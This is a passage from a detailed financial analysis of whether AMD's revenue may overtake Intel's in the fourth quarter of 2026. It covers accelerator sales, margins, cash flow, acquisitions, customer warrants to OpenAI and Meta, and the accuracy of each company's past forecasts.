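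| Period | AMD accelerator revenue ($ billion) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 7.0 | Calculated from the analysts' 2026 forecast and growth rate |
| Q4 2025 | 2.65 | The Next Platform |
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 to 2.6 | Wells Fargo |
| Q2 2026 | 2.8 | S&P Global |
| Q3 2026 | at most 4.3 | Less than half of Data Center revenue |
| Q4 2026 | at least 6.1 | More than half of Data Center revenue |
| 2026 | 15 | Analysts' average forecast in March 2026 |

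Estimates differ on whether AMD's accelerators had already brought in more revenue than its server CPUs a year earlier, in the last quarter of 2025. The Next Platform estimates $2.65 billion for accelerators and $2.51 billion for EPYC server CPUs, while Aaron Rakers, an analyst at the bank Wells Fargo, puts EPYC slightly ahead. The Next Platform's accelerator figure includes $390 million of sales to China. Without them, it falls to $2.26 billion, below EPYC. If The Next Platform is right, accelerators will be regaining the lead in late 2026 rather than taking it for the first time.

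Such estimates are uncertain. This one subtracts a little for network cards and programmable chips, then uses AMD's hints to divide the rest. The method reportedly worked reasonably well until about the start of 2025, when AMD became more guarded about its accelerator business.

S&P Global (2026) reported in March that analysts expected AMD to sell about 258,000 MI400-series accelerators in 2026 at an average price of $30,926. Those sales would bring in $8.0 billion, slightly more than half of the $15 billion in accelerator revenue forecast for the year. Older accelerators would bring in the rest, roughly as much as all of AMD's accelerator revenue in 2025.

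A total of $15 billion is consistent with the estimates for individual quarters, though it may be slightly low. If accelerators brought in $2.8 billion in the second quarter, $4.3 billion in the third and $6.1 billion in the fourth, only $1.8 billion would remain for the first. That is less than The Next Platform's estimate for the previous quarter, even after subtracting sales to China from that estimate.

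Su's comments about 2027 also suggest a business of this size. On AMD's August call, she said an estimate of roughly $30 billion for Instinct revenue in 2027 was "probably too low", according to DIGITIMES's *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue may be too low*. Four quarters at $6.1 billion would come to about $24 billion.

### What the segment figures leave out

Even an exact figure for accelerator revenue would not give AMD's total revenue from AI, because some of its server CPUs are also used for AI and AMD doesn't say how many.

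Helios makes it harder to separate AI revenue from server revenue, because AMD may count a whole rack as AI revenue or assign the rack's EPYC processors to the server business. That choice would affect when accelerator revenue appears to overtake CPU revenue, but not the data-center segment's total.

Some AI revenue also falls outside AMD's Data Center segment. GamesBeat reports that cloud companies are buying more of AMD's embedded x86 processors to control data center networks, and AMD counts these sales in its Embedded segment. Eastmoney mentions rising sales of Radeon AI PRO graphics cards, which developers use to run models on their own computers. Conversely, some Data Center revenue doesn't come from AI, because some Instinct accelerators go to supercomputers for scientific simulations.

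Intel's figures for its Data Center and AI segment (DCAI) don't separate AI work from other uses of Xeons either.

### Would AMD still lead without AI?

The calculations below change one part of the fourth quarter at a time and leave everything else alone. They all start from these assumptions:

- Both companies reach the midpoints of their forecasts, $17.0 billion for AMD and $15.5 billion for Intel.
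- AMD's Data Center segment brings in $12.2 billion, half of it from accelerators, and its other businesses bring in $4.8 billion.
- Intel's PC revenue falls 20%, from $8.1 billion to $6.5 billion.
- Intel's DCAI revenue rises from $7.3 billion to $7.9 billion, which assumes that the rest of Intel stays level.

All figures are in billions of dollars. AMD's figures in the second and third rows are maximums, because accelerators may account for more than half of its Data Center revenue.

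| Scenario for Q4 2026 | AMD | Intel | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies meet their forecasts | 17.0 | 15.5 | +1.5 |
| AMD sells no accelerators | 10.9 | 15.5 | −4.6 |
| AMD's accelerator revenue stays at its Q3 2026 level | 15.2 | 15.5 | −0.3 |
| Intel's PC revenue stays at its Q3 2026 level | 17.0 | 17.1 | −0.1 |
| Both companies' data center revenue returns to its Q3 2025 level | 9.1 | 11.7 | −2.6 |

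Without accelerators, AMD would be far behind Intel, whatever the exact split of its data center revenue. AMD's lead is $1.5 billion at the midpoints of the two forecasts, and accelerators would account for all of it if they brought in that much. Even the largest lead the forecast ranges allow, $2.5 billion, is less than The Next Platform's estimate of AMD's accelerator revenue a year earlier.

AMD might have sold more CPUs if it hadn't been making accelerators, since both need wafers and packaging that are in short supply. But to match Intel, it would have needed another $4.6 billion of CPU revenue on top of about $6.1 billion, which means finding buyers for about 75% more server CPUs at the same prices, in a quarter when its sales were already growing very fast.

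If AMD sold only as many accelerators as in the third quarter, its revenue would be $0.3 billion below Intel's. The crossover therefore depends on a large increase in Helios deliveries during the forecast quarter, as well as on the accelerator business AMD had already built. The gap is well within the range of either company's forecast, so this scenario is close to a tie.

With steady PC sales, Intel's revenue would be about $17.1 billion, the same as analysts expected before Intel published its forecast. Moving Intel's forecast range up by $1.6 billion gives $16.6 billion to $17.6 billion, almost identical to AMD's $16.5 billion to $17.5 billion, so neither company would be clearly favored to have higher revenue.

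This scenario slightly favors Intel because it leaves AMD's PC revenue unchanged. If AMD's forecast includes a 10% fall in its own PC sales, reversing that fall too would add $0.3 billion to AMD's total and put AMD $0.2 billion ahead of Intel. AMD hasn't published a figure for its PC sales.

AI has also increased Intel's sales, so removing its effect from AMD alone would exaggerate the difference. If both companies' data center revenue returned to its 2025 level, AMD would lose $7.9 billion and Intel would lose $3.8 billion. Intel would then lead by $2.6 billion, compared with $6.4 billion if only AMD's data center revenue fell. Using the last quarter of 2025 as the baseline instead gives Intel a lead of about $2.2 billion.

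Attributing all data center growth since 2025 to AI, as in this scenario, overstates AI's effect because companies also bought CPUs for other reasons. That growth adds $4.1 billion more to AMD's revenue than to Intel's, while AMD's forecast lead is $1.5 billion. If AI caused the same share of the growth at both companies, a share of about 37% (1.5 ÷ 4.1) would be enough to account for AMD's entire lead.

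Growth in AMD's accelerator revenue is enough to account for the crossover, even if no CPU sales are counted as AI demand. Accelerators and smaller data center products together brought in at most about $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so accelerator revenue will have grown by at least $3.8 billion if AMD meets its forecast. Without that growth, AMD's revenue would be at most $13.2 billion, which is $2.3 billion below the midpoint of Intel's forecast.

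Data center demand also kept Intel ahead for longer. If DCAI revenue had still been $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Intel's total would have been $13.3 billion instead of $16.5 billion, and AMD's $13.4 billion would already have matched it. This calculation is artificial because much of the demand that helped Intel also helped AMD, but it shows how much Intel's lead depended on Xeon sales.

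### How much did each cause contribute?

The scenarios can't be added together to give each cause a percentage of AMD's lead. Removing AMD's accelerators reverses the lead, and keeping Intel's PC sales steady narrowly does too, so each would account for more than 100% of it. Dividing the change in the revenue gap among the causes is better because the shares add up.

Intel's revenue was $4.4 billion higher than AMD's in the third quarter of 2025. If AMD leads by $1.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, the gap will have shifted by $5.9 billion in AMD's favor. The table breaks down that shift using Intel's segment figures for the 2025 quarter. It assumes EPYC revenue of $2.3 billion in the same quarter, near the middle of the $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion range.

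| Cause | Shift toward AMD ($ billion) | Share of total shift |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AMD's accelerators | +4.1 | 69% |
| Growth in AMD's server CPUs | +3.8 | 64% |
| Growth in Intel's data center revenue | −3.8 | −64% |
| Fall in Intel's PC revenue | +2.0 | 34% |
| Everything else | −0.2 | −3% |
| Total | +5.9 | 100% |

AMD's server CPU sales grew much faster in percentage terms than Intel's data center business because they started lower, but both added about the same number of dollars, so their growth had little net effect on the revenue gap between the companies. The remaining shift comes mostly from accelerators, where AMD has a large business and Intel has hardly any.

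The accelerator share could be about 64% to 73%, depending on how much of AMD's 2025 data center revenue came from EPYC. It could be higher if accelerators bring in well over half of AMD's data center revenue in the fourth quarter. In that case, AMD's CPU revenue would have grown by less than Intel's data center revenue.

After subtracting Intel's growth from AMD's, data centers account for a similar share of the shift whichever starting quarter is used: 69% from the third quarter of 2025, 74% from the fourth quarter of 2025 and 67% from the third quarter of 2026. Starting from the fourth quarter of 2025 is useful because it compares the same season, and PC sales usually vary over the year.

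AI also contributed to the fall in Intel's PC sales, because AI data centers compete with PC makers for scarce memory chips. AI data-center demand would account for about 70% of the shift if the memory shortage caused none of that fall, and about 100% if it caused all of it. The true figure is probably in between, since tight company budgets also reduced PC sales.

This range doesn't depend much on how many server CPUs companies bought for AI agents. If agents and other AI work caused half of the growth at both AMD and Intel, they would have added about $1.9 billion to each company's revenue. AI demand would affect the comparison only if it had increased one company's CPU revenue by much more than the other's. AMD sells more of its chips to the cloud companies that run agents, but Intel's supply problems make it hard to tell how much of AMD's advantage comes from that demand and how much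 comes from customers who couldn't get enough Xeons.

### How much of the gap closed before the AI boom?

AMD's rise began before the past year, and AMD closed much of the distance to Intel in revenue before it had a significant accelerator business. The table shows the ratio of Intel's revenue to AMD's and the dollar gap between them. For full years, the gap is the quarterly average.

| Period | Intel's revenue as a multiple of AMD's | Intel's lead per quarter ($ billion) |
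|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 8.0 | 17.0 |
| 2022 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| 2025 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 0.9 | −1.5 |

Between 2015 and 2020, AMD's revenue more than doubled, and the ratio of Intel's revenue to AMD's fell. But Intel added almost four times as much revenue as AMD did, so the dollar gap between them widened.

Subtracting one ratio from another would give too much weight to the early years. A fall from 14 to 7 and a fall from 2 to 1 both mean that AMD doubled in size relative to Intel, but the first looks seven times as large. Logarithms solve this problem because they turn equal proportional changes into equal differences. The share of the ratio's fall that had happened by 2022 is:

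(ln 13.9 − ln 2.7) ÷ (ln 13.9 − ln 0.9) = about 60%

Applying the same method to later years, and dividing the dollar gap by ordinary subtraction, gives these shares:

| Period | Share of the closing, by ratio | Share of the closing, by dollar gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2022 | 61% | 21% |
| 2022 to 2025 | 20% | 37% |
| 2025 to Q4 2026 (forecast) | 19% | 42% |

The measures give different results because AMD started so small. Its average quarterly revenue grew sixfold between 2015 and 2022, from $1.0 billion to $5.9 billion, but this added only $4.9 billion. From 2022 to the forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue roughly triples, a smaller proportional increase that adds $11.1 billion.

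The ratio of AMD's revenue to Intel's is the better measure of how AMD grew to a similar size. Most of the rise in that ratio came before 2023, from Zen, EPYC, game consoles and the purchase of Xilinx, together with the fall in Intel's revenue in 2022. AI accelerators contributed very little to that earlier rise, since AMD didn't launch the MI300X until December 2023.

The dollar gap is more useful for explaining why AMD may pass Intel in the fourth quarter of 2026, because a $1.5 billion lead depends on dollars of sales. By that measure, the crossover comes mainly from AI. AMD's Data Center segment brought in about $1.5 billion a quarter in 2022 and should bring in at least $12.2 billion in that quarter. Revenue from its other businesses would rise only from $4.4 billion to about $4.8 billion.

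Since 2015, AMD's growth has contributed far more to the crossover than any decline at Intel. AMD's forecast of $17 billion is about 17 times its average quarterly revenue in 2015. Intel's forecast of $15.5 billion is 12% above its own 2015 average, before adjusting for inflation. Intel's decline since 2021 did make the crossover happen sooner.

Accelerator sales also couldn't have taken AMD past Intel without AMD's earlier growth. In 2016 AMD's revenue averaged $1.1 billion a quarter. Adding $6.1 billion in accelerator revenue to that would give $7.2 billion, less than half of Intel's forecast.

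## Does higher revenue make AMD the stronger company?

AMD caught up with Intel on gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) before it did on revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, AMD's revenue was $3.1 billion lower than Intel's, but its gross profit was about the same. If both companies meet their fourth-quarter forecasts, AMD's revenue will be $1.5 billion higher than Intel's, and its adjusted gross profit will be about $3.5 billion higher.

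AMD looks weaker on cash. Its growth uses up most of the cash it earns, and it has promised shares or money to some of the customers that growth depends on.

### Profit, investment and size

The table uses the third quarter of 2026 where possible and otherwise a period that allows a fair comparison. Profit figures follow GAAP.

| Measure | Period | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | Q3 2026 | 13.4 | 16.5 |
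| Gross margin | Q3 2026 | 54% | 43% |
| Gross profit ($ billion) | Q3 2026 | about 7.2 | about 7.1 |
| Operating profit ($ billion) | Q2 2026 | about 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Net profit ($ billion) | Q3 2026 | 2.4 | about 3.3 |
| Spending on property and equipment, as a share of revenue | 2025 (AMD: Q3 only) | 3% | 28% |
| Employees | End of 2024 | about 28,000 | 108,900 |
| Market value ($ billion) | 30 October (Intel) and 3 November 2026 (AMD) | about 790 | about 340 |

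Gross margin is a fair comparison even though only Intel owns factories. Intel's direct costs include running its factories and writing down their value over time. AMD's include what it pays TSMC, which covers the same kinds of cost plus TSMC's profit. Intel keeps both the manufacturer's and the designer's profit, so its margin should be higher when its factories do well. Intel's gross margin was 63% in 2015.

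Operating profit also subtracts research, sales and administration. AMD's rose to $2.8 billion in the third quarter, or 21% of revenue, as Blackwood reports.

Intel's net profit was higher than AMD's, even after falling 18% from a year earlier. But net profit is the least useful of these measures, because both companies' results depend partly on their own share prices. Intel's second-quarter loss came from the shares set aside for the US government, which produce a gain when Intel's share price falls. The price had fallen well below its June peak by late October, so the third-quarter profit may include such a gain.

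AMD's net profit is distorted too. AMD subtracted $1.097 billion from its operating profit for a change in the value of its customers' warrants. That would leave $1.7 billion, but AMD reported a net profit of $2.4 billion, so at least $0.7 billion must have come from other items, such as investment gains or tax benefits.

In 2024, AMD had about $920,000 of revenue per employee, compared with about $490,000 at Intel. This comparison overstates AMD's advantage, because Intel's headcount includes factory workers, while the people who make AMD's chips work for TSMC. Intel has since cut its workforce to 85,100.

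Investors value AMD at more than twice as much as Intel. AMD's market value was about 80 times its annualized third-quarter net profit, compared with about 26 times for Intel, so its valuation depends heavily on profits it hasn't yet earned. Such valuations can change quickly. AMD was worth more than $1 trillion when its shares passed $600, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*, but the shares closed at about $484 on 3 November.

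### Why did AMD's cash flow fall while its profit rose?

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its spending on property and equipment. Dina reports that AMD's free cash flow fell by almost two thirds in the third quarter. It had been $1.53 billion a year earlier, according to *#AMD*, a personal blog about company results (unclestocknotes, 2025), so the fall would leave a little over $0.5 billion.

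Over the same year, AMD's adjusted net profit rose 77% to $3.47 billion, but free cash flow was about $3 billion lower than that profit. AMD must have spent most of the difference on equipment and on products that customers hadn't yet paid for, because adjusted profit already leaves out stock pay and the warrant charge, neither of which uses cash.

AMD's inventory of finished and unfinished products reached $11.5 billion, which Eastmoney attributes mainly to preparation for data center sales. AMD has to order wafers, memory and packaging months before it can deliver an accelerator, and customers may pay some weeks after delivery. Payments for earlier products cover the cost of new ones when sales are steady, but when sales grow quickly, AMD has to fund a larger output from the previous quarter's smaller sales.

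AMD's fourth-quarter forecast can be used to estimate how much cash it needs for inventory as it grows. With revenue of $17 billion and a gross margin of 55%, its direct costs would be about $7.65 billion. Its current inventory is one and a half times that amount, or about four and a half months of sales. AMD expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, which would raise its average quarterly costs to about $10.6 billion at the same margin. If it kept the same ratio of inventory to costs, it would need about $16 billion of inventory, $4.4 billion more than it has now.

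This is a healthier reason for weak cash flow than falling sales, because AMD gets the money back if customers take the products. But AMD may have to write down chips it can't sell, as it did with the MI308 in 2025. Parts for Meta's custom accelerator could be hard to sell to anyone else.

Intel's cash goes mainly into factories. It spent $14.6 billion on property and equipment in all of 2025, while AMD spent $258 million in the third quarter alone. A factory can produce chips for many years, but it takes years to earn back its cost. AMD avoids that risk by having TSMC make its chips.

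### How racks can raise revenue more than profit

A Helios rack contains AMD's chips, along with memory, cables, power supplies and cooling equipment from other companies. If AMD sells the complete rack, the customer pays AMD for all of this, and AMD passes much of the money on to its suppliers.

Suppose AMD sells $100 of chips that cost it $44, for a gross profit of $56. It then adds $30 of parts bought from other companies and charges $33 for them. Revenue rises 33%, to $133, but gross profit rises only about 5%, to $59. The gross margin falls from 56% to 44%, even though AMD earns as much on its chips as before.

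How much of a Helios rack's price AMD can count as revenue depends on the contract. Under US accounting rules, a company records the full price of goods if it controls them before they pass to the customer. If AMD sells only the chips to Dell, and Dell builds and sells the rack, Dell records the revenue from the other parts. AMD sells Helios partly through companies such as Dell and HPE, so the amount AMD records probably varies by order.

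AMD's forecast gives some indication of the effect. It expects its adjusted gross margin to slip from 56% to about 55% in the fourth quarter, as Helios deliveries increase:

- Third quarter: 56% × $13.4 billion = $7.5 billion of gross profit
- Fourth quarter: 55% × $17.0 billion = $9.35 billion of gross profit

The additional $3.6 billion of revenue would bring in about $1.9 billion of gross profit, a margin of 51%. If AMD makes a 56% gross margin on its usual products and 10% on bought-in parts, those parts would make up about $0.4 billion of the additional revenue. Because AMD rounds its margins, the amount could be from $0.1 billion to $0.7 billion, but even $0.7 billion is less than half of AMD's forecast lead over Intel.

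If bought-in parts accounted for the whole $1.5 billion lead, AMD's overall margin would fall to about 52% unless its margin on everything else rose above 59%. Such a rise is possible because server CPU prices appear to have increased, and higher CPU profits could keep low-margin rack parts from pulling down the overall margin.

Causes other than racks, such as the rising cost of high-bandwidth memory, could fully explain the dip. Accelerators may also earn lower margins than EPYC processors, so selling more of them would lower the average margin. The forecast is consistent with some low-margin revenue from racks, but it is weak evidence that this revenue creates AMD's lead.

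### What Xilinx and Altera do to the comparison

Two deals involving similar businesses account for most of AMD's forecast revenue lead over Intel. AMD bought Xilinx in February 2022, and Intel sold 51% of Altera in September 2025. Xilinx and Altera had long been the two main makers of field-programmable gate arrays, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture.

AMD doesn't publish Xilinx's revenue separately. Most of it falls in the Embedded segment, which had revenue of about $3.5 billion in 2025, according to AMD, and $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The segment also includes AMD's own x86 processors for embedded equipment, but some products based on Xilinx's technology fall in other segments. A reasonable estimate of Xilinx's fourth-quarter revenue is therefore $1.0 billion, give or take $0.2 billion.

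Altera is smaller. Its revenue was $1.54 billion in 2024, or about $0.4 billion a quarter. Intel's forecast includes none of this.

The table adjusts the midpoints of the two fourth-quarter forecasts, in billions of dollars.

| Scenario for Q4 2026 | AMD | Intel | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forecasts as published | 17.0 | 15.5 | +1.5 |
| AMD had not bought Xilinx | 16.0 | 15.5 | +0.5 |
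| Intel had kept all of Altera | 17.0 | 15.9 | +1.1 |
| Both changes | 16.0 | 15.9 | +0.1 |

Without the deals, the two forecasts would be almost equal. AMD's lead is still real, since customers buy Xilinx's chips from AMD. But AMD paid for Xilinx entirely with new shares, so its original shareholders now own a smaller part of a larger company.

The purchase also affects AMD's reported profit. AMD is gradually writing down the value of technology it acquired, mostly from Xilinx, which is the main reason its GAAP gross margin (54%) is lower than its adjusted gross margin (56%).

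### What AMD gives its customers

AMD has given OpenAI and Meta warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares each, at one cent per share. Meta's warrant is dated 23 February 2026 (AMD, 2026), and OpenAI's dates from October 2025. Buying all 320 million shares would cost the two customers $3.2 million. The shares were worth about $155 billion at the closing price on 3 November, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026).

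The customers can't use the warrants yet. The shares vest, or become available, in stages, and each stage has several conditions:

- The customer must have bought a set amount of AMD's accelerators. The first stage depends on the first gigawatt.
- AMD's share price must have reached a target. The target for Meta's final stage is $600.
- The customer and AMD must have met technical and commercial conditions.

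None of the shares had vested by 26 September 2026. AMD's share price has passed $600, but Meta must also buy the accelerators for the shares to vest.

If all the shares vest, OpenAI and Meta will own about 16% of AMD, leaving existing shareholders with about 84%. Those shareholders would break even only if the agreements made AMD about 20% more valuable than it would otherwise have been.

The potential cost is large compared with the orders. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta may buy up to $60 billion of AI chips over five years. At $484 each, Meta's 160 million shares would be worth $77 billion, more than it would have paid for the chips. AMD didn't plan to give away that much, since its shares were worth far less when it signed the agreements. The shares rose partly because investors expected large AI sales, including sales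 under these agreements.

AMD has also agreed to invest cash in its customers. Dina (2026), in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*, reports that AMD has committed $5 billion to Anthropic and agreed in October to put $1 billion into a sale of new shares by Meta, after Nvidia had agreed to invest $3 billion. AMD's two investments total more than ten times its estimated free cash flow in the third quarter. Free cash flow leaves out purchases of other companies' shares, so the investments don't reduce it, but AMD still has to fund them.

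### How warrants reduce reported revenue

When a company gives a customer shares for buying its products, US accounting rules treat the shares as a discount. The example below shows how this works for a $1,000 sale.

1. AMD grants the warrant and estimates its value, allowing for the chance that some shares never vest. Suppose the value comes to $100 for every $1,000 of accelerators the customer is expected to buy.
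2. Until deliveries begin, the warrant has no effect on revenue.
3. The customer receives $1,000 of accelerators and pays the full price. AMD subtracts the $100 and records $900 of revenue.
4. AMD's share price rises, and the part of the warrant linked to this delivery is now worth $300. The additional $200 doesn't reduce revenue. AMD records it as a separate loss.
5. AMD repeats the valuation every quarter. If its share price falls, it records a gain.

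The fourth step explains the $1.097 billion charge in the third quarter. AMD had just begun shipping MI450 accelerators, so it had to start counting the parts of the warrants linked to those deliveries. Its shares had also risen a lot. In early November 2026 they traded at roughly three times their close of about $165 on the last trading day before AMD announced the OpenAI agreement. AMD had no comparable charge in the second quarter, before these deliveries began.

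Colliander reports that Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, expects the quarterly revaluations to grow. As AMD delivers more accelerators, it has to revalue a larger part of the warrants, so the same change in its share price has a bigger effect on profit. Adjusted results exclude the charge, which is reasonable for judging how well the business ran in one quarter, but the charge is a real cost to shareholders.

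The discount subtracted from revenue can total at most $26.4 billion, the value of 160 million shares at $165 each. That is $4.4 billion for each of the six gigawatts OpenAI has agreed to deploy. The actual deduction should be smaller, because the share-price conditions made it uncertain that all the shares would vest.

The warrants therefore make AMD's reported revenue lower than the amount its customers pay. AMD's $17 billion forecast is for reported revenue, so it should already include this deduction. Without the deduction, AMD's lead over Intel would be larger. The warrants may still have helped create that lead by giving customers a reason to order.

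### Are these sales circular?

Critics say AI companies are passing the same money around, because several of them are one another's customers, suppliers and investors. If AMD invested $1 billion in a customer that then spent it on AMD's accelerators, AMD would report $1 billion of revenue, but its cash would fall by the cost of making the accelerators. AMD would also own a stake in the customer, but that stake might turn out to be worth less than $1 billion.

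Other chip companies use such deals too. Colliander reports that Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and that Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares. Nvidia is looking for new ways to finance its customers' purchases.

Unlike an investment, warrants provide no money at first, so OpenAI and Meta must pay for accelerators before they can receive any shares. They could later sell those shares and use the proceeds to buy more accelerators. AMD's shareholders would then be paying for part of the orders by giving up some of the company, though AMD had spent no cash.

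Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that the incentives had played a role in some of the sales, but he thought customers' desire for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. Su told analysts in November that customers were already running their latest models on Helios.

*AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* (杨, 2026) reports that Helios had only reached testing at Meta by late October. But Meta clearly has a use for AMD's products. It was already using older Instinct accelerators to train AI models and choose what its users see, and it had installed millions of EPYC processors over several generations, many of them long before AMD invested in the company.

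A customer that uses the hardware has made a real purchase, but it may not be able to afford to keep buying. OpenAI is the more doubtful case. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall* (2026). At $10 billion per gigawatt, the lowest value that fits AMD's statements, OpenAI's six gigawatts would cost $60 billion. This is more than a year of its revenue, and OpenAI has many other expenses.

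AMD's shares were down 7.8% at midday on 4 December, after the report came out. Nvidia fell by almost as much after a report that it might delay a regulatory filing, and other chip companies also declined, so AMD's drop doesn't reflect only its dependence on OpenAI.

The size of AMD's cash investments roughly limits how circular each agreement could be. Anthropic may deploy up to two gigawatts, which would cost at least $20 billion, so AMD's $5 billion could pay for at most a quarter of that. If Anthropic buys less, AMD's money could cover a larger share. AMD's $1 billion investment in Meta is less than 2% of the $60 billion Meta may spend, and Meta has a large advertising business to pay for the rest. If customers spent $1.5 billion of AMD's money on its products in the fourth quarter, that would equal AMD's entire forecast lead over Intel, though nothing suggests they will spend it that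 quickly.

Orders from customers that receive no shares or investments from AMD would help show whether the critics are right, because they would be good evidence of independent demand. Microsoft and Oracle are already running Helios, and AMD isn't known to have given either company warrants or cash. Oracle is a weaker example, because it rents computing power to OpenAI. Repeat orders from OpenAI or Meta without new warrants would be stronger evidence than the first deliveries, because the original warrants gave both companies an unusual reason to buy.

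AMD's cash flow would also help show whether its customers can pay for their orders with money from their own businesses or from other investors. If they can, free cash flow should recover once AMD's growth slows and it stops adding to its inventory. If AMD has to keep investing in them to maintain their orders, those investments will rise along with its sales.

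## How likely is AMD's lead to appear, and to last?

AMD has a roughly 90% chance of reporting higher revenue than Intel in the fourth quarter of 2026, judging by how accurate both companies' past forecasts have been. Intel will almost certainly have higher revenue for 2026 as a whole, but AMD could fall well short of its 2027 forecast and still pass Intel that year.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

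Both companies have beaten the midpoint of their revenue forecasts in each of the past eight quarters. The table compares these midpoints with actual revenue, in billions of dollars. The last column shows how large AMD's lead would be in the fourth quarter of 2026 if both companies beat their current midpoints by the same percentages as in that row.

| Quarter | AMD forecast | AMD result | Difference | Intel forecast | Intel result | Difference | AMD's lead if repeated |
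|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 7.5 | 7.66 | +2.1% | 13.8 | 14.26 | +3.3% | 1.3 |
| Q1 2025 | 7.1 | 7.44 | +4.8% | 12.2 | 12.67 | +3.8% | 1.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 7.4 | 7.69 | +3.9% | 11.8 | 12.86 | +9.0% | 0.8 |
| Q3 2025 | 8.7 | 9.25 | +6.3% | 13.1 | 13.65 | +4.2% | 1.9 |
| Q4 2025 | 9.6 | 10.27 | +7.0% | 13.3 | 13.67 | +2.8% | 2.3 |
| Q1 2026 | 9.8 | 10.25 | +4.6% | 12.2 | 13.6 | +11.5% | 0.5 |
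| Q2 2026 | 11.2 | 11.54 | +3.0% | 14.3 | 16.13 | +12.8% | under 0.1 |
| Q3 2026 | 13.0 | 13.38 | +2.9% | 16.3 | 16.51 | +1.3% | 1.8 |
| Average | | | +4.3% | | | +6.1% | 1.3 |

The figures come from the companies' releases, except for AMD's forecast for the last quarter of 2025, which comes from the Associated Press' *Advanced Micro* (2025). Intel's midpoint for the second quarter of 2026 assumes its usual range of $1 billion.

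Intel has forecast more cautiously than AMD, so comparing the midpoints of their forecasts slightly exaggerates AMD's likely lead. If both companies beat their forecasts by their average amounts, AMD's revenue would be about $17.7 billion and Intel's $16.4 billion.

AMD's largest beat, 7.0% above the midpoint of its forecast, came partly from MI308 sales to China, which the forecast had left out because of US export rules. Those sales brought in about $390 million. Without them, AMD's revenue would have been 2.9% above the midpoint.

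AMD would lose its lead if it fell 8.8% short of its forecast midpoint while Intel hit its own, or if Intel beat its midpoint by 9.7% while AMD hit its own. Intel beat its midpoint by at least that much in two of the eight quarters, but AMD beat its midpoint in those quarters too. If both companies beat their midpoints by as much as they did in either quarter, AMD would still lead, though by only about $30 million if they matched the second quarter of 2026.

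Intel is unlikely to repeat those two large beats. In the second quarter, its factories produced more than it had expected while PC makers were still buying. Now PC orders are falling and Intel has lost output at Fab 28. To bring in another $1.5 billion from servers alone, it would need about 19% more data center revenue than its forecast seems to assume.

### What could make AMD miss its forecast?

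The risk of a bad quarter is hard to judge from eight good ones. For the third quarter of 2022, AMD forecast revenue of $6.7 billion and reported $5.57 billion, 17% less. PC makers had abruptly cut their orders, and AMD's PC revenue more than halved in three months. Intel had missed its forecast by 15% a quarter earlier, for much the same reason. A 17% shortfall now would leave AMD with about $14.1 billion, well below Intel's forecast range.

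PC makers are cutting orders again, but another collapse would widen AMD's lead. If PC revenue came in 20% lower than both companies expect, AMD would lose about $0.6 billion and Intel about $1.3 billion. AMD also says it has been more careful this time. Kovar reports that Su told analysts the company was matching its shipments to the number of PCs its customers were selling.

A delay to Helios is the bigger danger, because it would affect only AMD. The company's forecast implies at least $6.1 billion of accelerator revenue for the quarter, or about $0.47 billion a week. If AMD delivered everything three weeks late, about $1.4 billion of that revenue would move into 2027, which is nearly the whole lead. A shorter delay could move as much if AMD plans to deliver most of the racks in December, which is likely while production is still growing. A shortage of one cable or cooling part could cause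 such a delay, since AMD can't finish a rack without it.

AMD has allowed for a little more uncertainty in this forecast, with a range of 3% either side of the midpoint, compared with 2.3% for the third quarter.

The 90% estimate is a judgment that combines this record with the risk of a Helios delay. AMD would have led in all eight comparisons in the table, but none of those quarters depended so heavily on a new product.

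### When will the results come out?

Intel reported its fourth-quarter 2025 results in January 2026, and AMD reported on 3 February. If both keep to that schedule, their fourth-quarter 2026 revenues can be compared in early February 2027. Intel will probably report first, which will show how much revenue AMD needs to pass it.

A serious shortfall could become public sooner. AMD announced its 2022 shortfall on 6 October, almost four weeks before its full results, so a similar warning would probably come in early January.

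### Who leads for the whole of 2026?

Intel's revenue for the year should be about $9.6 billion higher than AMD's. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10.25 | 13.6 |
| Q2 | 11.54 | 16.13 |
| Q3 | 13.38 | 16.51 |
| Q4 (midpoint of forecast) | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| Total for 2026 | 52.2 | 61.7 |
| Total across the forecast range | 51.7 to 52.7 | 61.2 to 62.2 |
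| Change from 2025 | +51% | +17% |

AMD would need about $26.6 billion in the fourth quarter to match Intel for the year, far more than it could plausibly deliver.

AMD could pass Intel in annual revenue soon afterward. If AMD outsold Intel by $1.5 billion in every quarter from then on, its revenue over the latest four quarters would pass Intel's in the second quarter of 2027. By then, the four-quarter totals would no longer include the first half of 2026, when Intel had large leads.

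### What does AMD expect in 2027?

AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027 and its data center AI business to more than double, according to EconoTimes' *AMD expects revenue growth above 80% in 2027 on AI chip demand* (2026). The table converts these and AMD's other 2027 forecasts to billions of dollars, using estimates for 2026.

| | 2026 (estimate) | AMD's forecast | 2027 |
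|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 52 | up more than 80% | at least 94 |
| Data centers | 33 | more than 80% of total | at least 75 |
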